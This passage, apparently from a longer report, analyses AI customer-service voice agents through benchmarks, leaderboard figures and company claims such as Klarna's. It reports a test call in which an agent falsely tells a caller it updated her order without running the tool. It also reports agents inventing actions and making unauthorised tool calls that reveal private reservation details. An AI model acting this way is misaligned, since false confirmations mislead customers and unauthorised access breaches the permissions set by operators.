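Apart from Pittsburgh's bus callers, the customers described so far typed their requests. They press "send" when their message is complete and they expect an answer. On the telephone, a customer who pauses while reading out an order number may have finished or may be looking for the next digit, and the agent has to decide which.

Callers also speak while the agent is talking. They interrupt to correct it, say "mm-hmm" to show they are listening, or tell a child to wait. The agent should stop for the correction, keep talking through the "mm-hmm" and ignore the remark to the child, though all three are short bursts of speech in the same voice.

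The words are also harder to make out. A telephone line cuts off the high frequencies that help to distinguish "F" from "S", and traffic noise or an unfamiliar accent adds to the difficulty. People can often guess a misheard word from the rest of the sentence, but not the fourth letter of a surname or the last digit of a zip code. An agent needs these details to find the right account, so it often has to ask callers to spell them.

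### Answering within 200 milliseconds

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers, Enfield and colleagues timed people's answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The gap averaged about 200 milliseconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. But Levinson and Torreira pointed out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015) that speakers take about 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word. Listeners therefore have to start planning an answer while the other person is still talking, and predict when that person will finish.

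A simple voice agent waits for silence before it starts preparing its reply. If it waits 300 milliseconds, it will cut off callers who pause to think, but waiting a full second delays every reply by that much, on top of the time the agent takes to prepare it.

Language models solve hard problems more reliably when they first write out intermediate steps, but this delays the reply. A delay of a few seconds matters little in a text chat, but on the telephone a few seconds of silence suggest that the line has gone dead.

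In the November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, StepAudio 3 Realtime answers 99.7% of spoken reasoning questions correctly but takes almost nine seconds to start speaking. At the other extreme, Raon SpeechChat starts within 0.04 seconds but gets 57.5% right.

Most models fall between these two, and the conflict between speed and reasoning has eased. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 2.33 seconds to start speaking when set to reason at length. Artificial Analysis now reports 1.14 seconds, almost the same as with minimal reasoning, although the extra reasoning raises the model's score from 71.8% to 96.6%. However, a model could do well on this measure of delay by saying "let me check that for you" before it has an answer.

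### How τ-Voice simulates a call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of Sierra's text tasks into telephone calls: 114 for the retailer, 50 for the airline and 114 for the telecom company. The policies, tools and goal states are the same, so a voice agent's score can be compared with a text agent's.

GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, including "um" and spelled-out names. A speech synthesiser reads them in a chosen voice, and software then adds noise and reduces the sound to telephone quality. The caller and the agent exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, and either can talk during any step, so the conversation is full duplex. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, one language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should say "mm-hmm".

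The simulation can pause between steps to give the model playing the caller time to run. The agent doesn't detect the pause because these voice models' interfaces measure time by the audio received.

Each agent handled the tasks under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, the background was silent, and nobody interrupted. In the realistic condition, callers had more varied accents and phoned from a busy street or a room with people talking. Car horns, barking dogs and other sudden noises occurred about once a minute, and the line sometimes dropped a fraction of a second of speech. Callers also coughed, interrupted and spoke to other people.

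The three agents were OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio and xAI's grok-voice-agent. All three take in and produce sound without first turning the caller's speech into text.

### Three minutes about a jigsaw

Ray and colleagues annotated one retail call in detail, between Google's agent and a caller named Mei Patel. She is phoning from a busy street and speaks with a Sichuan accent. Her 1,000-piece jigsaw is too hard for her child, so she wants to exchange it for the easiest one. She also wants to correct her address, which she may have mistyped.

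The agent talks over her twice while she explains this. It then searches for her account under an email address she never gave, pat.doe@example.com, and tells her it couldn't find the account. She doesn't remember her email address, so the agent asks her to spell her name and give her zip code. It interrupts her again after the first letter of her surname, but she finishes, and the agent has found the right account a minute into the call.

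The agent asks the caller which problem to deal with first. She says "Jigsaw first", hears nothing for five seconds, and has to repeat herself. A little later she tells someone else "Give me a moment", and the agent stops what it is saying to tell her she can take her time. When she says "mm-hmm" two minutes in, the agent handles this better and keeps describing the 500-piece puzzles.

The agent asks whether she wants to exchange her jigsaw for one of those. "Yes, please," she says, and again hears nothing for five seconds. She moves on to her address, and the agent never makes the exchange.

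The address on file is 443 Maple Drive, which she corrects to 445. The agent changes her profile and confirms it. She asks it to use the new address for her orders too. It says it can update one of them and asks for her approval. It then tells her it has made the change, although it never called the tool, and she thanks it and hangs up.

The goal state required four changes to the records: her profile, the delivery address of two orders, and the jigsaw. The agent changed only her profile. Its last false confirmation is the same failure as in the boots example, this time in a real test run. A caller would have no reason to doubt it, because the agent had just used almost the same words to confirm a change it had made.

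Some of the agent's conversational faults also did more harm than others. Talking over the customer was rude but did not affect the outcome, whereas the agent fell silent after "Yes, please", when it should have exchanged the jigsaw. A real customer might have asked whether the exchange had gone through, but the simulated one moved on.

### Clean calls and realistic calls

The voice agents succeeded in 31–51% of clean calls and 26–38% of realistic ones, with each company's tasks given equal weight. GPT-5, working in text and reasoning before it answered, succeeded on 85% of the tasks.

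Most of the difference between text and voice therefore appeared before anyone added noise or interruptions. But speech wasn't the only cause, because the voice agents also ran on different models from GPT-5. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length, scored 54%, barely more than the best voice agent in clean calls. Much of the gap in early 2026 probably arose because voice models had too little time or ability to reason. A fairer comparison would connect the same text model to a speech recogniser and a synthesiser, which Ray and colleagues leave to future work.

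To see which difficulties mattered most, they added them to the clean retail calls one kind at a time:

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise and a poor line | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Realistic (all of these) | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by one. A company that tested only with American voices would have found the two about equally good, but some of its callers would have had much worse service with xAI's.

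Oddly, xAI's agent did better with every difficulty at once (39%) than with accents alone (30%). Ray and colleagues suggest that the other difficulties partly compensated for the accents, but a nine-point gap over 114 tasks could easily be due to chance. The effect of accents is twice as large and more credible.

Accent may not be the only cause, however. The five voices include a woman in her early eighties and a man from Dhaka who is instructed to sound slow, distracted and far away. They differ from the clean voices in age, pace and sound quality as well as accent. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative because all the voices are synthetic. Nobody has repeated the comparison with recordings of real callers.

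τ-Voice also examines whether the agent or the simulated caller was to blame for failures. It selected 39 tasks that agents usually passed under easier conditions and failed under harder ones, and two people reviewed all 91 failed calls. The agent made the first critical mistake in 79% of the failures that appeared when tasks moved from text to clean speech, and in 90% of those that appeared when the calls became realistic. These percentages apply only to failures on tasks that agents had already shown they could do.

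Mishearing accounted for 26 of the 77 failures caused by the agent, so perfect hearing would not have prevented most of them. Mistakes in reasoning or in following instructions accounted for 29, and in another 12 the agent made something up, such as an address update that never happened.

### Six details heard correctly

Mishearing caused problems mostly at the start of the call, when the agent had to identify the customer. The agent can't do anything else until it finds the account, and one wrong letter is enough to make that search fail.

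Suppose a request depends on six details, such as a first name, surname, zip code, order number, item and new address, and the agent hears each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it hears all six correctly in

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

or 74% of calls. The obvious remedy is to read each detail back. If the caller corrects every mistake and the agent has another 95% chance of hearing the correction, the figure rises to (1 − 0.05²)⁶, or 98.5%. The price is a longer call, as with the step-by-step bus system in Pittsburgh.

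This calculation is too optimistic, because whatever made the first attempt fail usually affects the second too. Ray and colleagues found that agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter.

Errors also cluster on particular callers. If the agent hears each detail correctly 99% of the time for nine callers in ten, and 59% of the time for the tenth, the average is still 95%, and the share of calls with no errors rises to 85%. But the callers it hears poorly get all six details across only 4% of the time, so one customer in ten can hardly use the service.

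### Good manners and completed tasks

τ-Voice also measures how the agents behaved in conversation. These are the results for realistic calls:

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a reply | 1.43 s | 1.39 s | 1.15 s |
| Replied when the caller had finished | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Stopped when the caller interrupted | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Talked over the caller's turns | 21% | 14% | 84% |
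| Kept talking through "mm-hmm" | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Ignored remarks to someone else | 45% | 10% | 21% |
| Completed the task | 26% | 35% | 38% |

OpenAI's agent stopped for every interruption but also for nearly every "mm-hmm". An agent that stopped at any sound would score 100% on yielding to interruptions and 0% on talking through an "mm-hmm", and one that never stopped would score the reverse. Changing how readily an agent stops only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To do well on both measures, it has to tell an interruption from an "mm-hmm", and none of these agents did so reliably.

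xAI's agent talked over callers in 84% of their turns, yet completed the most tasks. It would struggle to meet the phone-banking milestone's condition about annoying customers, however many cards it replaced. With only three agents, this could be a coincidence, but larger comparisons also find that conversational skill and task success are largely separate.

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice models in August 2026. Five of the benchmark's six settings are service lines, such as a bank's or an insurer's, whose callers have already failed to solve the problem themselves. In the sixth, the agent guides a pedestrian through a city. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed the most tasks, at 49.0%, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best turn-taking and completed 43.3%. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring distracting sounds and had respectable turn-taking,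 but completed only 1.1% of tasks.

Nova did well on a measure that rewards inaction, as the do-nothing agent did on τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent that rarely acts can easily ignore a cough. Bhosale and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often an agent does less work than the task needs. This rate predicted failure better than any other measure of the agent's behaviour.

Sound quality did not reliably indicate how many tasks a model would complete either. GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its smaller version had the best-sounding speech, but the larger model completed 2.3 times as many tasks as the smaller one.

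All five models had trouble with the credentials callers gave to identify themselves, mishearing about one in six. If the errors were independent, a model would hear three credentials correctly only 57% of the time. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, 10.4%, but xAI's model completed more tasks despite an error rate of 14.4%.

Completion rates varied greatly with the subject of the call. Under the same test conditions, GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67.4% of the travel tasks and 20.0% of the banking tasks. This seems to conflict with *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, a conference talk by Ray, which attributes 94.8% of voice agents' failures to conversational skills that every domain shares rather than to knowledge of the domain. They could both be right if banking calls require more of those skills.

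### Voice agents in late 2026

Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later account of the benchmark, reports that the best score for a voice agent rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast in April 2026. Sierra attributes the last 29 points, gained in about two months, to a voice model that reasons before it acts.

Artificial Analysis ran the same Grok model itself and got 52.1%. A note on its Chinese-language leaderboard says that it uses version 2.0 of the benchmark and averages three trials, which may explain some of the difference. Its scores are best compared with each other:

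| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Realtime-1.5: 38.8% | GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra: 74.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio: 22.8% | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking: 68.6% |
| xAI | Grok Voice 1.0: 52.1% | Grok Voice 3.0: 71.6% |
| Phonic | – | Phonic 1: 79.9% |

Phonic 1 scores about ten points below the average of the best text scores for the same three companies, although different organisations ran those tests. The large gap between voice and text in the March paper is therefore out of date, at least for these tasks. DuplexWorld's top score of 49.0% also came from a model that xAI has since replaced twice.

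GPT-Live-1 handles the conflict between speed and reasoning by splitting the work between two models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes one model that listens and speaks continuously and a separate text model, such as GPT-6 Astra, that does the harder reasoning and calls the tools. The caller can keep talking while the text model works.

This arrangement can fail in a new way because one model talks to the caller while another carries out the request. If the caller changes their mind while the second model is working, the first has to pass the change on in time. The first must also report what the second did, rather than what the caller hopes to hear. OpenAI's guide to evaluating such agents therefore recommends tracing each request from the caller's words, through the tools the agent ran and the final records, to what the agent told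 the caller.

Artificial Analysis measured the 74.5% using settings that Sierra had chosen for GPT-Live-1, including extra instructions to leave reasoning and tool calls to the second model. The other models received only the standard instructions.

Conversational scores are still a poor guide to task success. GPT Realtime Mini, from October 2025, scored 95.7% on Artificial Analysis' test of how systems handle pauses, interruptions and "mm-hmm". GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra scored 94.9% but completed nearly five times as many τ-Voice tasks. Conversational scores also depend on who measures them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 beats GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 points on Full Duplex Bench, but Artificial Analysis found that they scored about the same on the part of that benchmark it uses.

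Artificial Analysis also asks people to complete a simple task, such as booking a dental appointment, with each of two unidentified voice models and choose the one they prefer. Their favourite was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning, which completed only 26.2% of the τ-Voice tasks. Across the 22 models with both scores, the correlation between people's preferences and τ-Voice scores is just 0.23, which could be due to chance with so few models.

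Gemini 3.8 Live shows why people might reasonably prefer an agent that does worse on τ-Voice. Extended thinking raised its τ-Voice score from 30.1% to 68.6%, but its preference rating fell by 108 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would choose the version without extended thinking about 65% of the time. That version was also slightly better at the simple tasks people were doing, with a success rate of 93.2% against 89.1%. For booking a dental appointment, the extra thinking seems only to have added delay. A company whose callers mostly want appointments could sensibly choose the version without it.

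### More than one person on the line

A couple may call their bank on speakerphone, and one of them may have no right to move money from the account. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μ-Bench*, tested voice agents in such situations in November 2026, with two to seven simulated people who interrupt one another and have different goals and permissions. (Sierra had already used the name for an unrelated test of speech transcription, which Barres dates to April.)

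An agent succeeds only if it handles every person's request properly and reveals nothing private. GPT-Realtime-2 had the highest success rate in scenarios where the agent could use tools, at 65.4%, and Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest without tools, at 62.2%. Every agent that completed any tasks did worse with larger groups. The success rates of the four agents with tools fell by about 20–29% when the group size rose from two or three people to between four and seven.

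Overlapping speech explains only part of the difficulty. When Lin and colleagues made the participants speak one at a time, the success rate of a weaker model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, rose from 19.4% to 26.8%. Telling the model who was speaking, to whom, and what each person wanted raised the rate only to 31.4%. It still couldn't keep track of everyone's requests and reconcile them.

The four agents with tools also broke rules while reaching correct outcomes. In one restaurant scenario, Cameron, who had no right to look up the reservation, asked how many people it was for. Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for Avery, who did have that right, and answered. Unauthorised tool calls occurred in 22–72% of conversations, depending on the agent. When Lin and colleagues counted only successes without such calls, GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell from 65.4% to 52.5%. τ-Voice would miss many of these breaches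 because it uses τ-bench's method of grading by the final records.

### The habitability gap

Roger Moore, a speech technology researcher at the University of Sheffield, argues that making a machine sound more human can make it harder to use. A system is "habitable" if people can say what they need using only language it can process, a sense of the word that dates to the linguist W. C. Watt in 1968.

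A keypad menu is crude but usable, because it lists its few options. When a warm voice asks "How can I help?" without listing any, callers speak as they would to a person and soon say something the system can't handle. In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016), Moore calls this mismatch between people's expectations and the machine's abilities a habitability gap. As systems become more flexible, usability first rises and then falls, and would recover only when their abilities came close to a person's. Moore says spoken language may not work well at all between such unequal partners, but also suggests that designers could learn from how people talk to children and dogs.

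Interviews from the same period support the idea that voice assistants raised false expectations. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 users of assistants such as Siri and found that their expectations differed greatly from what the systems could do. The assistants' jokes added to the problem by suggesting intelligence the systems lacked. For *What Can I Help You With?* (2017), Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues interviewed people who had tried assistants but rarely used them. The assistants' humanlike qualities led these people to compare them with human assistants, which made the systems' limits more noticeable. They also worried about privacy and felt embarrassed talking to a phone in public, so disappointed expectations were only one reason they rarely used assistants.

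Both studies are small, and neither changed the voice while keeping the assistant's abilities the same. They show a gap between what users expected and what the assistant could do, but they don't show that a more human voice caused it. Luger and Sellen's users might have expected just as much from a plainly robotic voice if advertisements had promised an intelligent assistant.

Experiments that did vary the voice give Moore less support. *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne and colleagues, 2020) found that listeners rated more humanlike synthetic voices as more likeable and less eerie. But liking a voice is different from getting something done with it, as the preferences for Gemini show. *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices in human-computer dialogue* (Cowan, Branigan and colleagues, 2015) measured behaviour instead. People tend to copy the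 sentence structures of whoever they are talking to, and a more humanlike voice didn't measurably change how much they did so.

The stronger objection is that Moore's systems understood very little. A caller to a modern voice agent can phrase a request in almost any way, and speaking naturally may even help. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live-1, Yelp's chief technology officer reports that callers now speak in "fuller, more natural sentences" and that the company handles calls better. On Moore's account, those sentences should have been beyond what the system could understand. The report comes from a satisfied OpenAI customer in a product announcement, but it is consistent with the GPT-5.2 study, in which a terse customer took longer to serve than a talkative simulated one.

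Moore's worry still applies to what an agent does after it has understood. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, a post on Hugging Face by the voice company Hume, concludes that voice models "have become better at speaking than actually listening". Mei Patel's agent understood her request to update her order and answered in the right words but didn't carry it out. A keypad menu would have served her better if it played a recorded confirmation only after updating the order.

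A company could test the effect of the voice directly by randomly assigning callers to hear the same service agent in either a humanlike or a plainly synthetic voice, then comparing how many requests the agent completed with each.

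## Klarna's assistant: success as the company measures it

Companies that deploy service agents usually publish figures on how much work the agents do, and rarely publish experiments on them. The best-known figures come from Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. Its assistant runs on OpenAI's models and answers customers in a chat window. On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, as Fortune (2024) reported.

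OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about its work with the company, lists the results from the assistant's first month:

- It had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.
- Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, because it resolved errands more accurately.
- Customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.
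- Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profits in 2024.

The page gives no method, audit or comparison group for any of these figures. It doesn't explain, for instance, whether the 25% compares the assistant with human agents in the same month or with the month before its launch.

### What Klarna said next

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna was hiring again after a pause of more than a year, so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, which quotes the interview, reports that the new staff would work remotely, logging in much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" whose work Klarna outsourced.

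Many headlines treated this as the end of the experiment. A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was getting more work. It handled about 1.3 million errands a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. It had also learned to explain why Klarna had refused someone a service.

The two interviews are compatible, since Klarna was mainly changing who did the human part of the work while the assistant's part kept growing. But the admission about quality is hard to reconcile with Klarna's results for the first quarter of 2025, in which the company claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after the assistant's launch, according to CX Dive. In the same article, an analyst named Leggett describes complaints about generic answers and calls Klarna almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". Quality may have fallen in ways that the satisfaction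 scores missed, or Siemiatkowski may have been talking mostly about the outsourced human agents, but it isn't clear from his remarks.

In September 2025, Siemiatkowski told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). His remark covered more than customer service, since Klarna had also used AI to produce marketing and replace Salesforce software.

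By February 2026 he was describing two tiers of service, with AI for basic enquiries and people for "VIP" service. Klarna was recruiting its keenest customers as part-time agents, and he said satisfaction scores were "through the roof". Mitchell (2026) reports these remarks in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* and adds that Klarna has deleted the press release about the 700 agents.

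The headline figures grew over this period:

| Date | Work equivalent to | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 full-time agents | $40 million expected in 2024 |
| March 2025 | more than 800 | $39 million in 2024 |
| November 2025 | 853 | about $60 million |

The second row comes from Klarna's filing for its US share listing, as reported by The Information, and the third comes from an earnings call covered by CXM (2025).

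### Checking the arithmetic

If 700 people handled 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle about 3,300. At 11 minutes per conversation, that would take 600 hours a month, nearly four times a full-time job. The figures can only be right if human agents handled about four chats at once. That is plausible, and Kantrowitz mentions customers waiting for a person who is handling several. In that case, the 11 minutes would measure how long the customer spent, much of it waiting for replies. Cutting that to two minutes benefits customers, but it is little evidence that the assistant solves problems better.

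The 2025 figures of 1.3 million errands and 800 people imply about 1,600 errands per person, half the earlier workload. Klarna may count several conversations as one errand, or the errands may have become harder. If an errand is the same as a conversation, and the assistant still handled two-thirds of chats, the total number of chats must have fallen by more than 40% in a little over a year. Klarna also gave Kantrowitz the same figures for repeat enquiries and time as in 2024, although the assistant was supposedly taking on harder work by then.

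The savings are also unclear. If the $60 million is a running total since launch, only $21 million of it came in the first nine months of 2025, so the assistant was saving less per month than in 2024 even though it was doing the work of more people. If it is a yearly figure, the savings had grown by half.

Klarna's accounts offer a partial check. The newsletter Fintech Takes took Klarna's customer service and operations costs from the company's listing document: $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant's launch and by $37 million in the year after. Companies must include audited annual accounts in such a document, so these figures are much more reliable than the claims about 700 or 853 agents, though auditors don't check why costs fell.

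The assistant could still have saved $39 million in a year when costs fell by only $37 million, because a saving is measured against what the company would otherwise have spent. The value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so service costs might well have risen without the assistant. But management estimated what Klarna would have spent, and since costs were already falling quickly in 2023, another plausible estimate would make the saving much smaller.

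Klarna's results from February 2026 cover the whole company. Klarna says that between late 2022 and late 2025 its headcount fell by 49% and its operating expenses by 8%, while revenue grew by 104%. Siemiatkowski says that the assistant reduced outsourcing and that nobody at Klarna lost their job to it. If so, most of its effect on customer service jobs wouldn't appear in Klarna's headcount, because outsourced agents aren't employees.

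### Contained, resolved and assumed resolved

The claim about two-thirds of chats is closer to a containment rate, the share of enquiries that end without being passed to a human agent, than to a resolution rate, the share in which the customer's problem was solved. None of the headline figures measures resolution. Containment is easy to measure because the chat software records every transfer, but the software doesn't record whether a customer who closed the window was satisfied.

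Suppose 10,000 customers contact a company and 6,700 of them never reach a person. Within a week, 1,000 of those 6,700 write again about the same problem, and another 700 give up. The assistant has solved the other 5,000 problems. Its containment rate is 67% and its resolution rate is 50%.

The customers who return because the assistant failed them the first time can even raise the containment rate. If the company counts their 1,000 second attempts as new enquiries, and the assistant keeps all of those from reaching a person too, it has contained 7,700 of 11,000 enquiries, and the rate has risen three points to 70%.

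Many companies that sell service agents now charge for each resolution, which makes the definition a matter of money. When the software company Intercom launched its agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents per resolution. It counted a resolution if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if the customer left without asking for more help. The second kind is an "assumed" resolution. Applied to the example, that price gives three different bills:

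| What counts as a resolution | Number | Rate | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer never reached a person | 6,700 | 67% | $6,633 |
| The customer also didn't return within a week | 5,700 | 57% | $5,643 |
| The problem was solved | 5,000 | 50% | $4,950 |

On the loosest definition, the company pays $1.33 for each problem that the agent really solves.

Assuming a resolution is often reasonable, because customers who learn when their parcel will arrive seldom stay to say thank you. Counting only those who confirm would badly underrate a good agent. Waiting a week to see who returns removes many false successes, but the 700 customers who gave up are still counted as resolved. To find them, the company has to ask customers or check its records.

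Even a confirmed resolution can be false. The customer in the boots example would have confirmed that the problem was resolved, and the shop would have paid 99 cents even though the promise was false. A one-week check would also miss the problem if the customer waited ten days before asking where the boots were.

Pricing per resolution, which Sierra also uses, has an advantage over pricing per conversation, because the seller earns nothing from an enquiry it passes to a person. But it gives the seller a reason to make human staff hard to reach. The buyer can limit this by choosing the definition of a resolution and auditing a sample of conversations, though a buyer that mostly wants fewer calls has little reason to do so.

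By 2026 the industry was at least talking about resolution. *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (Knight, 2026) reports that the analyst Zeus Kerravala, speaking at an online event in September, argued that companies should judge agents on whether they completed what the customer needed. The event featured four companies that sell contact-centre technology, and Kerravala was making a recommendation, not reporting how well their agents perform.

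Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its board signed in February 2026, describes a survey that asks customers whether first-line support resolved their reason for getting in touch. The passage gives no results, and the consumer metrics listed a few pages later are complaints and contacts about privacy, security and marketing. The survey covers phone and chat, so results broken down by channel, and by whether the customer dealt with a machine or a person, would be more informative than any of the 2024 figures.

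### The machine gets the easy enquiries

A resolution rate for the assistant still couldn't be compared directly with one for Klarna's human agents, because the assistant answers simple questions, such as whether a payment went through, while people get the more complex problems. This division of work is sensible, but it biases every other comparison between the two as well.

Suppose two-thirds of enquiries are easy and take a person 5 minutes, and the rest are hard and take 23. The average is 11 minutes, the same as Klarna's old figure. An assistant then takes over all the easy enquiries and finishes each in 2 minutes. It looks more than five times as fast as a person when compared with the old average, but it is only two and a half times as fast on the same enquiries. The human agents work as fast as before, but their average rises to 23 minutes because they now handle only the hard enquiries.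 Comparing the two new averages would make the assistant look more than eleven times as fast.

The same selection could produce Klarna's other results. People with simple questions are less likely to ask again, so the assistant could get fewer repeat enquiries even if it were no more accurate than a person. It could also match human agents on customer satisfaction while giving worse service, since customers with a simple question should be easier to please than those disputing a debt.

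In the example, two-thirds of the enquiries take up 30% of the human agents' time, so automating all of them would leave 70% of the work. Something like this seems to have happened at Klarna. If two-thirds of its chats were the work of 800 people, an equally difficult remaining third would be the work of 400. Yet Klarna still had a few thousand outsourced agents in May 2025. Some answered telephones or worked part-time, but harder enquiries probably account for part of the difference.

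Klarna could remove the bias by sending a small random share of all enquiries to human agents and comparing their outcomes with the assistant's. If people solved 78% and the assistant 75%, Klarna would need about 3,100 enquiries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1.3 million errands a month, the assistant handles that many in under two hours, so sample size is no obstacle, though checking the outcomes would take longer.

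### A study with a comparison group

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer service, does have a comparison group, but it studied an AI system that assisted human agents, not one that customers dealt with directly. It covered about 5,000 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large software company. The system read each conversation as it happened and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

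The company introduced the system gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so some agents had it months before others. This let the three economists compare each agent's change in performance with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. Suppose agents who get the system go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved issues an hour, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2. The waiting agents improved by 0.2 without the system, so that much of the improvement would have happened anyway, perhaps because the software had fewer faults that season. The system's effect is the other 0.3, or 15% of the starting rate.

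Their results roughly matched this. Access to the suggestions raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, mostly because agents finished each chat sooner and handled more at once.

Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%. With the system, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is because the system had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so its suggestions helped newcomers work more like them but offered the best agents little that was new. Agents kept some of their gains when the system was down, so they had probably learned from its suggestions rather than merely copied them.

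The comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised experiment because managers decided when most agents got access, and the agents they chose early might have been about to improve anyway. Comparing agents with their own earlier performance removes fixed differences between them, but it doesn't rule out this bias. The design is still far stronger than a company's before-and-after figures, and it avoids Klarna's selection problem because people handled the chats in both groups.

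The 15% result measures how much the system helped people who read every suggestion before it reached a customer and could discard the bad ones. The study therefore doesn't show how many problems the system would have solved alone. An AI agent that is wrong one time in ten might be very useful to an expert who can spot the errors but dangerous for a customer who can't. The system was also built on a model from the GPT-3 family, which is far weaker than anything a company would deploy in 2026. A modern system might help experts more, or leave less for novices to do.

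Assistance can still reduce staffing. If each agent resolves 15% more issues an hour, the company can handle the same number in 13% fewer hours. That saving is much smaller than two-thirds of chats, but it applies to hard enquiries as well as easy ones.

Some companies report much larger gains. L'Oréal's advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the company's tools reduced handling time by 64%, which would let an adviser handle 2.8 times as many cases. That reduction seems plausible for advisers who spent most of their time clicking through screens, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured more than handling time, since a case can be short without being resolved.

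### Cutting jobs before checking the calls

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many customer service staff it still needed. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had overlooked relevant business considerations and that the jobs had not been redundant.

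The bot may have prevented 2,000 calls a week, but if other calls increased by more than that, the staff would have been busier than before and the bank would still have needed all of them. The bank's own figure was also weak support for cutting 45 jobs. Someone who takes three calls an hour handles about 110 in a working week, so 2,000 calls are the work of about 18 people. To do the work of 45, the bot would have had to take over unusually long calls, and bots tend to take short ones.

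This case involves one bank and a small number of jobs, and the reversal doesn't show that the bot worked badly. The bank's mistake was using the number of calls the bot handled to estimate how many people it no longer needed. Klarna made the same inference when it compared its assistant to 700 agents, and no union has had a reason to test it in public.

There is still little evidence from 2026 on staffing, and most of it comes from companies and their suppliers. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, down from more than 3,000, mostly by not replacing people who leave. That forecast covers the whole company, not customer service alone. Neither Klarna's figures nor L'Oréal's combine staffing with an independently checked resolution rate, so we can't tell from them whether a company needs fewer people because its AI agent solves more problems or because it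 has decided to answer fewer of them.

Predictions from within the industry vary just as widely. In Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI*, Matthias Goehler of Zendesk, which sells customer service software, expects AI to replace 80% of the human work in text channels within a year or two, and in voice within three to five years. Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, expects it to replace some jobs, but not in a "huge wave". Improvements in the underlying models support Goehler's prediction. Scores on τ-bench and τ-Voice have risen greatly, and newer agents can probably handle much of what Klarna's assistant once had to pass on. But 80% of enquiries may be far less than 80% of the work, because some enquiries take much longer than others, as the 5-minute and 23-minute ones show.

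### Adoption as evidence

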